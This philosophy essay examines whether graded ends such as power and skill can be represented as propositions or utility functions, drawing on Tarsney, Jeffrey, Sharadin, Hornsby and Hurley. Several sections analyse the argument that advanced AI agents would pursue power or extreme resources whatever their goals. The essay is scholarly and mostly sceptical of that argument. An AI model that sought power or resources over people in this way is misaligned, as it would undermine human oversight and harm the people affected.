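Suppose the treasurer scores 8 for power over budgets and 2 for power over appointments, while the personnel director scores 3 and 7. Neither has more power overall until we decide how much each kind counts. If budgets have weight w and appointments have weight 1 − w, the treasurer's total is 8w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 6w, and the director's is 3w + 7(1 − w), or 7 − 4w. The totals are equal when w is one half, and the treasurer has more power overall only when w is greater than that.

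The mayor's total is 7 + 2w, which is higher than both of the others as long as budgets have positive weight. We didn't need the weights to see this, because the mayor has at least as much power as each of the others in both respects and more in at least one.

Without weights, we can't say that the treasurer and the director have equal power. If they did, raising the treasurer's power over budgets from 8 to 8.1 would give him more power than the director. It does not, since 8.1 and 2 is no easier to compare with 3 and 7 than 8 and 2 was. Equal weights settle the comparison only if the two scales have comparable units. Doubling all the numbers for appointments would leave the mayor ahead of both, but it would put the director ahead of the treasurer by 17 to 12, even though nothing in the city had changed.

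The same problem arises for the cellist, who can work on her intonation or her sight-reading, and for a scholar who can know a little about many things or a lot about one. "More skill" and "more knowledge" have a clear meaning when one person is ahead in every respect. Otherwise we have to weight the different respects, and people with different purposes will weight them differently.

### Tarsney's definition of power

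Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a formal account of power that leads to a similar result. The account is part of a debate about whether advanced AI systems would seek power over people whatever their final goals, because power is useful for almost any goal. To assess this claim, Tarsney needs a way to compare how much power two positions give an agent without knowing what the agent wants.

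Tarsney represents a position by a decision tree, which has points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens, and final outcomes. A strategy specifies what she will do at each choice point, and it gives each outcome a probability. He calls this assignment of probabilities a lottery. Her power in a position consists in the set of lotteries she could bring about by her choice of strategy. Roughly, she has more power if this set is larger, and Tarsney considers four ways of making "larger" precise.

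To represent ignorance about what an agent wants, he imagines that her preferences were picked at random. Each outcome is equally likely to be the one she prefers, every pattern of preferences is possible, and she is almost certainly not indifferent between all the outcomes. He also assumes that she maximises expected utility, that is, she chooses the lottery with the highest average value to her. He then asks which of two positions, A and B, she is likely to choose.

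| Sense of "more power" | A gives more power than B if | An agent with unknown goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A makes available every lottery that B does, and others | is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A would include B's range, and more, if some outcomes traded places | is at least as likely to choose A |
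| Permuted interiority | A would extend B's range in every direction if some outcomes traded places | is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |

We can compare more positions if we can swap outcomes for one another. If one official chooses between a park and a school, and another between a bridge and a tunnel, neither can do what the other can. But someone who doesn't know what either wants has no reason to say that one has more power.

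Even so, many pairs of positions remain unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every pair and also guarantee that an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one. To see why, suppose a vacant site will become a park, a school, flats or a car park. The holder of one position can veto one option, and chance then picks among the other three with equal probability. The holder of another position can raise the probability of one option to one half, which leaves one sixth for each of the others.

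A politician who would be happy with anything except the car park should prefer the veto, because it makes a good outcome certain, while influence makes one only five-sixths likely. A politician who cares only about getting the park should prefer influence, which gives him a chance of one half instead of one third. If we don't know which kind of politician he is, we can't say which post he is more likely to take.

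All positions can still be put on one scale. To compute one natural measure that Tarsney mentions, we find, for every set of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent could give to getting one of them, and then take the average. The veto and the influence both average 31/48, so they give the same power by this measure, but neither politician is indifferent between them. A complete scale of power therefore doesn't determine what someone who wants power as a means will choose.

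One could reply that power is the ability to bring about what one wants, and Tarsney agrees that this is a natural reading of the word. On that reading, the veto gives the first politician more power and influence gives the second more. Each can rank every position, but only by using his other goals. Someone who wants power purely for its own sake has no further goal from which to derive the weights, so unless he cares more about some kinds of power than others, there is no answer as to which post would give him more of what he wants.

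Tarsney's definition also makes power unlike water, because several people can each have absolute power at once, but they cannot each have all of the same water. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend could bring about any outcome with certainty, which is what Tarsney means by absolute power.

Absolute power avoids the difficulty about ranking. It is the best position for anyone who maximises expected utility, whatever her goals, and coming close to it is nearly as good. On a smaller scale, the mayor's post is better than the treasurer's whether a politician cares about budgets or appointments.

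### Where the grammatical test goes wrong

Some count nouns name ends that leave open what would achieve them, so the grammatical test of whether a noun takes "many" doesn't reliably separate these ends from ones like winning an election. A lonely man wants a friend, and a young lawyer wants a career. The clause "that he have a friend" doesn't specify how close the friendship should be, and careers go better or worse over decades. "Licence" is also a count noun, but a clause can state the end of someone who wants a driving licence quite well.

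Some nouns resemble mass nouns but name things that don't come in degrees. "Tenure", in the sense of a permanent post, takes no article and has no ordinary plural, but it makes no sense to ask how much tenure a lecturer has. If she wants tenure, her end is that she get it, and the university will either grant it or refuse. Other mass nouns, such as "research" and "journalism", name things that come in amounts but not in degrees. Someone devoted to research can do more of it, but there is no higher degree of research for her to reach, and in this respect her end resembles an activity.

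Someone who nearly achieves a propositional objective has still failed to achieve it, although near misses can make such objectives seem to come in degrees. A student who misses the pass mark by one point comes closer to passing than one who misses it by thirty, but both fail. The near miss may still be worth something to the first student, perhaps because it shows that she has learned a lot, but then it has served her pursuit of knowledge, not her objective of passing. By contrast, a politician who hoped for a great deal of power and got only a little does have some of what he was pursuing.

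The word "more" can hide this difference. Zamparelli notes that almost any noun can follow it in comparisons of how well a thing fits two descriptions, such as "this device is more tablet than PC". Similarly, "It was more a draw than a win" means that "draw" describes the result better, not that the team won to a small degree.

Finally, languages differ in which nouns they treat as mass and which as count. "Luggage" is a mass noun in English, while "bagage" is a count noun in French, but English and French travellers whose suitcases have gone missing plainly want the same kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions* (2012) raises a similar doubt about inferring facts about the world from grammar, and warns that a theory of water and iron is unlikely to apply to wisdom, pain or speed, although the nouns behave alike grammatically.

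When someone names her end with a noun that takes "much", we have reason to expect that she can have more or less of it. But we can't infer from the noun whether a single scale measures the end, or whether a clause could state it in full. Perhaps "skill" is just a short name for a level that the cellist could describe if we asked her.

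## Whether propositions or a utility function can capture such an end

Suppose the cellist agrees to measure her playing on a scale from 0 to 10, where 3 is a competent amateur, 7 is good enough for a professional orchestra and 10 is as good as anyone has ever been. The scale is a simplification, since intonation and sight-reading may not combine into a single number. But it makes the view that every end is propositional as easy as possible to defend. If propositions can't express what she wants even when a single number measures her skill, they probably can't express it in more realistic cases.

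### From one threshold to a utility function

A threshold proposition says that someone has at least a given amount of something, for example that the cellist reaches at least level 7. Making such a proposition true may be all that some musicians want, such as a player who cares only about qualifying for an orchestra. But because the proposition is either true or false, someone with only this objective would have no reason to prefer level 6 to level 2, and would have nothing further to pursue after reaching level 7. The cellist, however, prefers any higher level to any lower one, and she keeps practising after the audition.

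The obvious remedy is to use more thresholds. There are ten propositions of the form "she reaches at least level n", and her level is the number of them that are true. At level 6, six are true and four are not. Wanting more skill then means wanting more of these propositions to be true. This also works for the councillor who has power and still wants it, because he has passed some thresholds and not others.

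The steps needn't all matter equally to her, so we can give each threshold a weight and let the value of a level be the sum of the weights up to that point. Conversely, we can start with any utility function that rises with her level from zero and set each threshold's weight to the increase in utility at that step. If utility is the cube of the level, for example, the weights for reaching levels 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 7 (8 − 1) and 19 (27 − 8). A weighted list of threshold propositions and a rising utility function therefore contain the same information. If skill varies continuously, there are infinitely many thresholds, but the idea is the same.

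This reduction doesn't require partly true propositions. Each threshold is either passed or not, and the degrees come from how many she has passed and how much each one counts.

### The cellist's choice

The cellist has to choose between two plans for the next three years. Under plan A she stays with her present teacher and reaches level 6 for certain. Under plan B she rebuilds her technique from scratch, which has an even chance of taking her to level 8 and an even chance of leaving her at level 2. Which plan is better depends on how we represent what she wants.

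| What she maximises | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching level 7 | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Expected number of thresholds reached | 6 | 5 | A |
| Expected utility, if utility equals the level | 6 | 5 | A |
| Expected utility, if utility is the cube of the level | 216 | 260 | B |

With a single threshold, how the plans compare depends on where we set it. If her objective is to reach level 5, plan A is better, because it succeeds with probability 1 and the other plan with probability 0.5. If her objective is to reach level 9, neither plan gives her any chance.

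With all ten thresholds, plan A makes the first six propositions true. Plan B makes the first two true for certain and gives each of the next six a probability of one half, so the expected number of true propositions is 2 + 3 = 5. These results must match those for utility equal to the level, because counting thresholds gives each one a weight of 1.

The weights also show why cubing the level reverses the result. Both plans secure the first two levels, and neither reaches level 9. Plan A makes levels 3 to 6 certain, while plan B gives a half chance of reaching all of levels 3 to 8. So B is better exactly when the weights of levels 7 and 8 add up to more than the weights of levels 3 to 6. With equal weights, levels 7 and 8 total 2 and levels 3 to 6 total 4. With the cube, the totals are 296 and 208. Squaring the level still leaves A slightly ahead, with an expected utility of 36 to B's 34.

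None of these utility functions is unreasonable. The cube might suit a cellist who hopes to be a soloist and sees little difference between the lower levels, while equal weights might suit one who plays quartets with friends. Both cellists think more skill is always better, but they would choose different plans.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains why this is bound to happen. If we know only the order in which someone ranks the options, any numbers that preserve that order represent her ranking equally well. But switching between such sets of numbers can change expected values. An even chance of 2 or 4 has a higher expectation than an even chance of 0 or 5. If we replace the 5 with a 10, the four numbers stay in the same order, but the second gamble now has the higher expectation. "More skill is better" gives only an order, and cubing the levels preserves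 that order.

To learn more than the order of her preferences, we have to find out which gambles she prefers. Frank Ramsey suggested how to do this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the idea in 1944. We offer the cellist a choice between level 6 for certain and a gamble between level 8 and level 2, and vary the chance of level 8 until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that chance is two thirds, her utility for these levels is proportional to the level. If it is about 41 per cent, the cube of the level fits. Enough questions of this kind determine her utility function, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

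The method works only if her preferences rank every pair of options without going in circles, respond smoothly to small changes in probability, and satisfy independence. Independence means that whatever two gambles have in common makes no difference to which of them she prefers. Many people violate it in an example that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s. In one version, they prefer $2,400 for certain to a draw in which 33 tickets out of 100 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But they also prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400. The second choice is the first with $2,400 taken away from the same 66 tickets on both sides, so no utility function for money fits both preferences.

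All these people want more money rather than less. So it seems someone can pursue an amount of something even though no utility function for the amount represents her choices. A decision theorist might answer that winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400 is worse than simply winning nothing, and that we should treat these as different outcomes. A utility function can then represent her choices, but it depends on more than how much money she ends up with.

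### Jeffrey's theory

In the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, people desire outcomes and have beliefs about states of the world. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, which he presented in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), people desire and believe propositions. Even an action is a proposition, one that the agent can make true. Of the standard decision theories, Jeffrey's suits a propositionalist best.

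Jeffrey's central equation gives the desirability of a proposition p in terms of the different ways in which p could be true. If p₁, p₂ and so on are these ways, no two of which can hold together, then:

Des(p) = Des(p₁) · P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂) · P(p₂ | p) + …

Here P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given that p is true. For example, suppose the desirability of each level of skill equals the level's number. The cellist thinks that if she reaches at least level 7, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will be at level 7, a 30 per cent chance of level 8 and a 10 per cent chance of level 9. The desirability of "she reaches at least level 7" is then 4.2 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 7.5. If she becomes more optimistic about how far past level 7 she would get if she reached it, the proposition becomes more desirable, although her ranking of the levels hasn't changed.

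The equation also lets us explain why having power isn't enough for the councillor while treating everything he wants as a proposition. He is certain that he has power, so supposing that he has it adds nothing to what he already believes, and "he has power" is exactly as desirable as his present prospects. "He has more power next year" can be more desirable than that.

Jeffrey also doesn't need a list of final outcomes. We could divide "she is at level 7" according to the quality of her tone, and divide each of the results again. The cellist can therefore assess a proposition without a complete description of success, which she presumably doesn't have.

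On Jeffrey's theory, however, an agent's preferences may not settle what she believes and wants. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences satisfying Jeffrey's conditions can always be represented by a probability function and a desirability function. But more than one pair of functions may fit the same preferences, and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two such pairs can even differ on which of two propositions is more probable. The philosopher James Joyce doesn't regard this as a defect, since he sees no reason to expect preferences alone to reveal exactly what someone believes.

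### What a representation of preferences shows

Propositions can therefore represent a graded end, at least for someone with orderly preferences. Philosophers who accept this can still disagree about what it is to have such an end. On one view, pursuing skill consists in having a certain pattern of preferences, so there is nothing left to explain once we have written down the utility function. On the opposing view, the cellist has these preferences because she is pursuing skill, and the utility function describes the preferences that result from that pursuit.

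A familiar argument against identifying ends with preferences is that two people can have the same preferences and different ends. Suppose one cellist wants skill for its own sake and another wants it because her orchestra pays by ability. Both rank the ten levels of skill in the same way. But this ranking doesn't capture all their preferences. If we also ask how much each wants to reach level 8 without being paid for it, the first will want it much more than the second. Someone who identifies ends with preferences will say that this difference in preferences is the difference in ends.

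That person will find it harder to explain how the would-be soloist and the quartet player can both be pursuing skill, since their utility functions differ. The best answer is probably that pursuing skill means having any utility function that rises with skill. That seems right but incomplete, because whatever leads the soloist to choose plan B is then no part of pursuing skill.

A more serious difficulty is that people often have no preference until they have thought about the options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it isn't obvious that everyone can compare making two more people literate with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that someone could fill the gaps in her preferences without becoming inconsistent. The cellist may have no view about plans A and B when she first hears of them.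 Whether she decides on A or B after a week's thought, we can find a utility function that fits her decision. But that function didn't guide her, because the preference it represents didn't exist while she was deciding.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), an essay on how to specify the effects of an artificial mind, gives a political example of this kind. People who value parliamentary government want a parliament's members to deal with whatever comes up, including problems nobody has thought of yet, by hearing different points of view, trying to persuade one another and negotiating a plan. Wanting this is not the same as wanting any particular budget or law. According to Benson-Tilsen, we could work out a preference ordering of possible worlds from the parliament's decisions, but only after the fact. To get the ordering in advance, we might have to simulate the proceedings. We would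 also need a vocabulary for describing the worlds, and that vocabulary can change. A parliament of 1800 couldn't have described the possible ways of dividing up the radio spectrum, let alone ranked them.

The example doesn't establish that valuing parliament is non-propositional. "Parliament decides the budget" and "the government carries out whatever parliament decides" are both propositions, and a supporter of parliament can say in advance that she prefers worlds where they are true to worlds where a general decides. She can't yet say which budget she will want the government to carry out, because that depends on a vote that hasn't taken place.

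So each view of ends fits part of her ranking. She preferred parliament to the general from the start, and that preference explains what she does, while her ranking of the budgets results from the process she values. Similarly, the cellist already prefers level 6 to level 2, but she may form a preference between the two plans only by reasoning further about what she is aiming for.

### What it means to promote an end

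People also assess single actions by asking whether they promote an end. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin starts from the widely shared view that someone has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of her goals. If I want to stay dry, I have a reason to open my umbrella, unless it is full of holes. But philosophers disagree about what counts as promoting a goal.

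On probabilistic accounts, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more probable than it would be on some baseline. Taking inaction as the baseline creates a problem. Sharadin imagines Artie, who will get a job at Princeton if he does nothing and will lose it if he even follows up his application. Doing nothing gets Artie the job, but on this baseline it doesn't promote his goal, because it can't make the job more probable than it would be if he did nothing.

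Comparing the action with not doing it works no better. Suppose Artie will get the job if he writes to either the head of the department or the dean, and he would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job but doesn't raise his probability of getting it, because he would have got it anyway.

A third option is to compare the probability after the action with the probability just before it. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, test this option with Bertie, who wants to finish a marathon. His chance of finishing is 95 per cent if he trains regularly, 20 per cent if he trains sporadically and 0.1 per cent if he doesn't train. He is conscientious and 88 per cent likely to train regularly, so his overall chance of finishing is about 86 per cent before he starts. Training sporadically lowers that chance to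 20 per cent, so on this account it doesn't promote his goal, although it is clearly much better than not training at all.

Their solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Training sporadically promotes Bertie's goal compared with not training at all, but not compared with training regularly. Similarly, plan B promotes the objective of reaching level 7 compared with plan A.

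Fit-based accounts count an action as promoting a goal if it makes the world a better match for the goal's content, whether or not it makes achieving the goal more probable. Sharadin gives the example of Sia, who wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach. A world in which she has counted 99 per cent of them fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half, so each grain she counts promotes it. The account is meant to cover goals that nobody could achieve. Someone who wants to live forever seems to have a reason to take a pill that adds a thousand years to her life, even if it leaves her chance of living forever at zero.

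DiPaolo and Behrends (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, think that another desire explains the reason to take the pill. Anyone who wants to live forever probably also wants to live for another thousand years, and the pill satisfies that desire outright. If someone wants to live forever but lacks this second desire, it isn't obvious that she has a reason to take the pill. They say the same about someone who has three bars of chocolate, wants six and is offered a fourth.

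In effect, they replace one goal and its degrees of fit with several threshold propositions. I think they are right about the cellist. If she wants only to reach level 7, because the orchestra requires it, then improving from level 2 to level 6 and stopping there does nothing for her. If it seems worth doing, that is because we assume she also wants to play better than she does. Sharadin, in *Checking the Neighborhood*, still holds that someone can promote a desire without making its satisfaction more likely. His example is the desire that none of one's desires ever be satisfied, which can't be satisfied without contradiction.

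### Promotion and the pursuit of power

Sharadin uses these accounts to assess the argument about AI and power that Tarsney also examines. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, very capable artificial agents with almost any goals would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Sharadin takes the same reasoning to apply to power, and thinks neither account of promotion supports it.

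On the contrastive version of the probabilistic account, whether an action promotes a goal depends on what the agent would do instead. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but few agents will face that choice. Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but for many goals it brings no benefit. Sharadin's example is his own goal of buying a stick of gum at the corner store, for which a dollar is as good as a million. Someone who wants to be middle class even has a reason to avoid extreme wealth.

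The fit-based account supports Bostrom even less. A world in which Sharadin has an extra dollar does not fit his goal of buying gum any better, because the goal is about gum. Money might help him achieve a goal by making success more probable, but that explanation relies on the probabilistic account.

The gum example may be less convincing than it looks. A million dollars would help if the price had gone up or the shop had just closed, so it may very slightly raise the probability of success. An agent that cared about nothing else would then have some reason to want the money. Sharadin could reply that this reason would be extremely weak, and that getting a million dollars takes time and can go wrong.

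Sharadin makes a similar reply about open-ended goals, such as calculating more and more digits of pi. Bostrom would have to show that most agents are likely to have goals of this sort. And even if having extreme resources is better for such a goal than having moderate ones, it doesn't follow that pursuing extreme resources is better. Sharadin says he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. His argument leaves open what an agent should do if it can acquire resources easily and safely, and it is weakest there.

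### Promoting an end that comes in degrees

The probabilistic account needs a goal that is either achieved or not, and "the probability of skill" doesn't mean anything until we say how much skill. We could use the probability that the cellist will play better than she does now. If she is at level 4, that probability is 1 under plan A and 0.5 under plan B, so plan A is better. But if she is already at level 6, it is 0 under plan A and 0.5 under plan B, so plan B is better. This measure also ignores how much she would gain or lose.

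In *Promoting Scientific Progress* (2025), Dellsén addresses a similar problem about science, where progress comes in amounts. He points out that something can lead to progress without promoting it. A botched experiment may prompt scientists to repeat the work successfully, but the mistake didn't promote progress if they would have made more had the experiment gone well the first time. On his account, an event promotes progress to the extent that the expected amount of progress (the possible amounts weighted by their probabilities) is greater if the event happens than it would otherwise have been.

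Dellsén uses objective chances to say what promotes progress, and a person's own probabilities to say what she can rationally expect to promote it. The distinction also matters for the cellist. If she hires a teacher with an excellent reputation whose methods are in fact very likely to injure her hand, she can rationally expect the lessons to promote her skill even though they don't promote it.

On this account, plan A promotes her skill better than plan B, because its expected level is 6 rather than 5. This assumes that the levels are equally spaced. If the numbers only rank performances, we could replace them with their cubes, and plan B would promote skill better. Even if the levels are equally spaced, the would-be soloist may reasonably choose plan B, despite its lower expected skill, because the highest levels matter so much more to her. What promotes skill would then differ from what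 promotes her satisfaction with the outcome.

The fit-based account is easier to restate when nothing is uncertain, because it then needs only an ordering of worlds. One world fits the end of skill better than another if the cellist has more skill in it. No world has to fit perfectly, so the account works even if there is no highest level of skill. But this ordering doesn't tell us how to compare plan A with a plan that might lead to either of two worlds. Sharadin and Dellsén therefore combine fit with probability, so that an action promotes a desire, compared with another action, if its expected degree of fit is higher. This requires numbers for fit. If we use the cellist's level, the comparison is again 6 to 5, so both accounts use the same calculation.

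Sharadin's point about gum doesn't apply to ends like hers, since money for lessons and a better instrument could be useful at any level short of the top, but his distinction between having resources and pursuing them still does. Suppose she could work in a bank for three years to pay for the best teacher in Europe, with a 50% chance of reaching level 8 and a 50% chance of losing the habit of practising and sinking to level 2. Having the money would be good for her playing, but pursuing it would give her an expected level of 5, and she can reach level 6 without taking the job.

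## Whether we pursue actions and things or only outcomes

Accounts of promotion treat the cellist as aiming at an outcome, such as her having reached level 7. But if someone asks what she intends to do this afternoon, she will probably say "play the suite", which describes an action rather than a state of the world. Many philosophers think the difference is only one of wording, because intending to play the suite is just intending that one play it. Others think she intends an action, and that a that-clause misdescribes it. If they are right, some of what people aim at is not a proposition, whatever we say about power and skill.

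### Why many philosophers think we intend propositions

In *Intending, knowing how, infinitives*, Hornsby (2016) rejects the propositional view of intention and traces it partly to the idea that beliefs, desires and intentions are states that cause one another and cause behaviour. For example, the cellist's desire to play the suite and belief that the score is in the cupboard would together cause an intention to open the cupboard. Philosophers explain how such states interact in terms of the relations between their contents, and this is simplest if all the contents are of one kind. Beliefs have propositions as their contents, so it is natural to say the same of desires and intentions.

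Another source is a view of practical reasoning. John Broome points out that people express intentions by saying "I will". If Chris says "I will play the suite", she says that Chris will play the suite, which is true or false. Broome assumes that an infinitive and a that-clause are two ways of expressing a proposition, so he takes "Chris intends to play the suite" to report an intention whose content is that proposition. David Velleman agrees about the content, but he thinks that someone who intends something represents the proposition as true, and aims to do so only if it really is true, whereas Broome thinks she is set to make it true.

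"I will play the suite" expresses Chris's intention, but it doesn't follow that the sentence gives the content of her intention. A father can express his love for his daughter by saying "She is the best thing in my life", but he loves his daughter, not the proposition that she is the best thing in his life. So Broome's argument depends on his assumption about infinitives, which Hornsby disputes.

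### Infinitives and things one can do

An infinitive has no tense or subject, and "to play the suite", unlike "She plays the suite", is neither true nor false. So the cellist seems to intend something that anyone might do, which Hornsby calls an "act". The cellist and her teacher can intend the same act, and the teacher may have done it many times already. Acts in this sense are not events. Even if the cellist intends something very specific, such as to play the suite tonight at her sister's house on a borrowed cello, no performance exists yet, and none will if she falls ill.

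English also allows "intends that", as in "he intends that the lecture start on time". Hornsby argues that even this clause doesn't state a proposition, because its verb is subjunctive ("start", not "starts"). This is not a strong argument, since the subjunctive may reflect the kind of attitude rather than its content. We say "the doctor insists that he rest" but "the doctor believes that he is resting", yet he does what the doctor insists on only if it becomes true that he is resting. Likewise, "that she win the election" can state a propositional objective, although nobody would assert "she win the election".

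Hornsby has a better argument. Someone who intends to pay the bill can carry out her intention by paying it. If she says "I intend that I pay the bill", she suggests that she will see to it somehow, perhaps after the restaurant has corrected a mistake. "I intend to pay" doesn't suggest this gap between the intention and the payment.

Hornsby also imagines Aelfric, a powerful man who intends that the Chair of the Board of Management speak to the Regent. He has forgotten who the Chair is, so he looks through some labelled photographs, finds the Chair's, and decrees that the man in it shall speak to the Regent. He doesn't realise that the photograph is of himself. Aelfric now intends that a certain man speak to the Regent, and he is that man, but he doesn't intend to speak to the Regent. So intending to do something can't be the same as intending that a certain person do it, even when that person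 is oneself.

The standard propositionalist reply is that Aelfric lacks an intention about himself *as himself*. The philosopher Jason Stanley follows linguists who posit an unpronounced pronoun, written "PRO", before infinitives. On his view, "Hannah intends to go home" contains this hidden subject, which stands for Hannah the way "I" does when she thinks about herself. David Lewis's theory that people want properties for themselves deals with the amnesiac politician in much the same way.

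Hornsby finds it hard to see what proposition Hannah could intend. If it contains the thought that only Hannah can express by "I", nobody else can think it, yet anyone can be told what Hannah intends. A propositionalist will answer that the same puzzle arises for belief. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he himself was making the mess. He acquired a new belief, so everyone needs some account of first-person thoughts. Hornsby replies that Perry may simply have come to ascribe a property to himself. She adds that Hannah, who has made a decision rather than a discovery, stands in a comparable relation to an act.

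Another example is harder for the propositionalist to explain. A gloomy man buys a ticket to a comedy so that he himself will laugh for once. He knows that he is the person he has in mind. But he doesn't intend to laugh, as he might intend to laugh at his employer's jokes, because he wants the play to make him laugh. "That he himself laugh" fits both intentions. The propositionalist can distinguish them by saying that, with his employer, the man intends that he himself laugh *intentionally*. But the added word brings back the notion of intending to do something, which the that-clause was supposed to explain.

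Hornsby argues that intending to do something is more basic than intending that something be the case, because nobody could have it in her power that a lecture start on time unless there were things she could do, such as ring a bell. Her argument is convincing as a claim that we need the first notion to understand the second. It doesn't settle what the content of an intention is, because a propositionalist can accept that "intentionally" is indispensable and still put it inside a proposition.

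### Intending and knowing how

Hornsby finds support for her view in a second verb phrase that takes an infinitive, "know how". Intellectualists hold that knowing how to swim is knowing a truth, roughly that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. Gilbert Ryle rejected this in 1949. Someone who asks "Do you know how to get to the station?" usually wants information, and a fact will answer the question. But someone who asks "Do you know how to swim?" normally wants to know whether the other person can swim, and may have no interest in how it is done.

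Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who revived intellectualism in 2001, find it very plausible that if someone does something intentionally, she knows how to do it. Nobody can digest food intentionally, for instance, apparently because digesting isn't something one knows how to do. Hornsby accepts the principle and extends it to intention. A person may intend to do something before she knows how, but not if she thinks she could never know how. If intending and knowing how both relate people to acts, that explains why we can intend only the kinds of things we could know how to do.

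An intellectualist can instead explain the connection by saying that the contents of the intention and the knowledge concern the same act. The choice between these explanations depends on whether knowing a fact could ever amount to knowing how to do something. The cellist may know that a smooth shift requires her to release the pressure of her thumb first, and still be unable to do it. Stanley and Williamson would say that she knows this fact but doesn't grasp it in the practical way that a good player does. Their opponents will suspect that "grasping it in a practical way" just means being able to do it.

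### Who has to prove what

The view that intentions have acts as their contents is also called the Do-ables View. *Propositionalism about intention* (2018) argues that this view should be the default. According to the paper, philosophers usually assume the propositional view without arguing for it in detail, but a metaphysical constraint that any account of intention must respect puts the burden of proof on propositionalists. The paper concludes that no argument in the literature meets this burden.

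A burden-of-proof argument can succeed even if propositionalism is true, so it matters what arguments propositionalists can offer. They can appeal to consistency. Something is wrong with a cellist who intends to play in Vienna on Friday and believes she will be in Oslo all that day. If the content of her intention is that she plays in Vienna on Friday, the conflict is between two propositions that can't both be true. A defender of the Do-ables View has to say instead that her belief rules out her *doing* what she intends. That explanation is nearly as simple, but it relies on her intention having a condition of success, and a proposition states that condition.

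Propositionalists can also point out that they need only one kind of content for "intends to" and "intends that". But their opponents can also manage with one kind, by explaining "intends that" in terms of "intends to". On their account, to intend that the lecture start on time is to intend to see to it that it does, and seeing to something is an act. Neither consideration gives us much reason to abandon the natural reading of "she intends to play the suite".

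### Two senses of bringing something about

Even if the cellist intends an act, she may perform it for the sake of an outcome. Many philosophers think that every end is a state of affairs the person is trying to bring about. Paul Hurley argues against this view in *Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2024) and earlier papers. His main target is consequentialism, the family of ethical theories on which the rightness of an action depends on how good its outcomes are. He thinks much of its appeal comes from a mistake about action.

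In *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle* (2019), Hurley separates two senses in which an action might bring about a state of affairs. In the first, everyone who completes an action brings something about, whatever her reasons. If the cellist has promised to play at a friend's wedding and does so, she makes it true that she plays. Hurley first called this the deflationary sense and, in *Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, calls it the constitutive sense. In the second, the rationalizing sense, someone brings about a state of affairs only if its value is her reason for acting. A woman who donates to famine relief to prevent a famine does this, but the cellist seems not to if she plays because she gave her friend her word.

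Every action brings about some outcome, but it doesn't follow that every action aims at one, though the two claims are easy to confuse. The first would still be true if nobody ever acted for the sake of an outcome.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion anyway. In 1970 Thomas Nagel described performing an act as a "degenerate case" of promoting its occurrence. On this view, the cellist aims at the state of affairs in which she keeps her promise, and she brings it about by keeping her promise. Douglas Portmore similarly says that someone who runs just for the sake of running does so to bring it about that she runs.

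Hurley objects that keeping the promise would then have to be both the outcome she aims at and her means to it. This is not a serious difficulty, because Nagel could say that keeping the promise *realises* the outcome rather than causing it, just as the woman who doesn't shout at the drunk under her window is being civil by not shouting.

Hurley's point about alternative means is harder to answer. If the cellist's aim is the outcome that she keeps her promise, she should be open to any reliable way of bringing it about, including hypnosis. Her friend might reasonably feel that she had missed the point. The outcome theorist will probably say that she wants the outcome that she keeps her promise out of respect for her friend. Hurley replies that the cellist is then acting out of respect for her friend, and the value of the outcome adds nothing further to her reasons.

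She does aim at the outcome in some of her other actions, however. If she sets two alarms for the morning of the wedding, she is trying to bring it about that she keeps her promise. It would be odd to set them if she had no reason to keep it, so the outcome matters to her because keeping the promise does. This agrees with Hurley's view that it is good that she keeps her promise because she has good reasons to keep it, not the other way round.

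### What a that-clause says about a desire

Hurley applies the same reasoning to desire. The standard account of action, as he reconstructs it, includes three claims: that an agent's desires and beliefs supply her reasons for acting, that we can put every desire into propositional form, and that this form captures everything relevant about the desire without changing it. He grants the first for the sake of argument and criticizes the third. If we rewrite "she wants to play the suite" as "she wants it to be the case that she plays the suite", we replace an action with an outcome as the object of her desire. We also replace her reasons for playing with reasons for making it happen that she plays.

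Hurley still finds a use for the that-clause, and he explains it with a distinction borrowed from Talbot Brewer. Strong propositionalism is the view that the real object of every desire is a proposition. Weak propositionalism is the view that for every desire there is a proposition whose truth is necessary and sufficient for attaining the desire's end. Someone who accepts only the weak view can say that the cellist wants to play, and that "she plays the suite" states what will be true once she has done what she wanted. For Hurley, the proper role of the propositional form is to record what a desire makes true if the person acts on it successfully.

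The weak view is easy to accept for an ordinary action like playing the suite. It is harder to apply to the councillor, because "he has power" can be true without his getting what he wants. In the book, Hurley says that the propositional form captures a necessary condition for satisfying a desire, and this more modest claim does fit the councillor.

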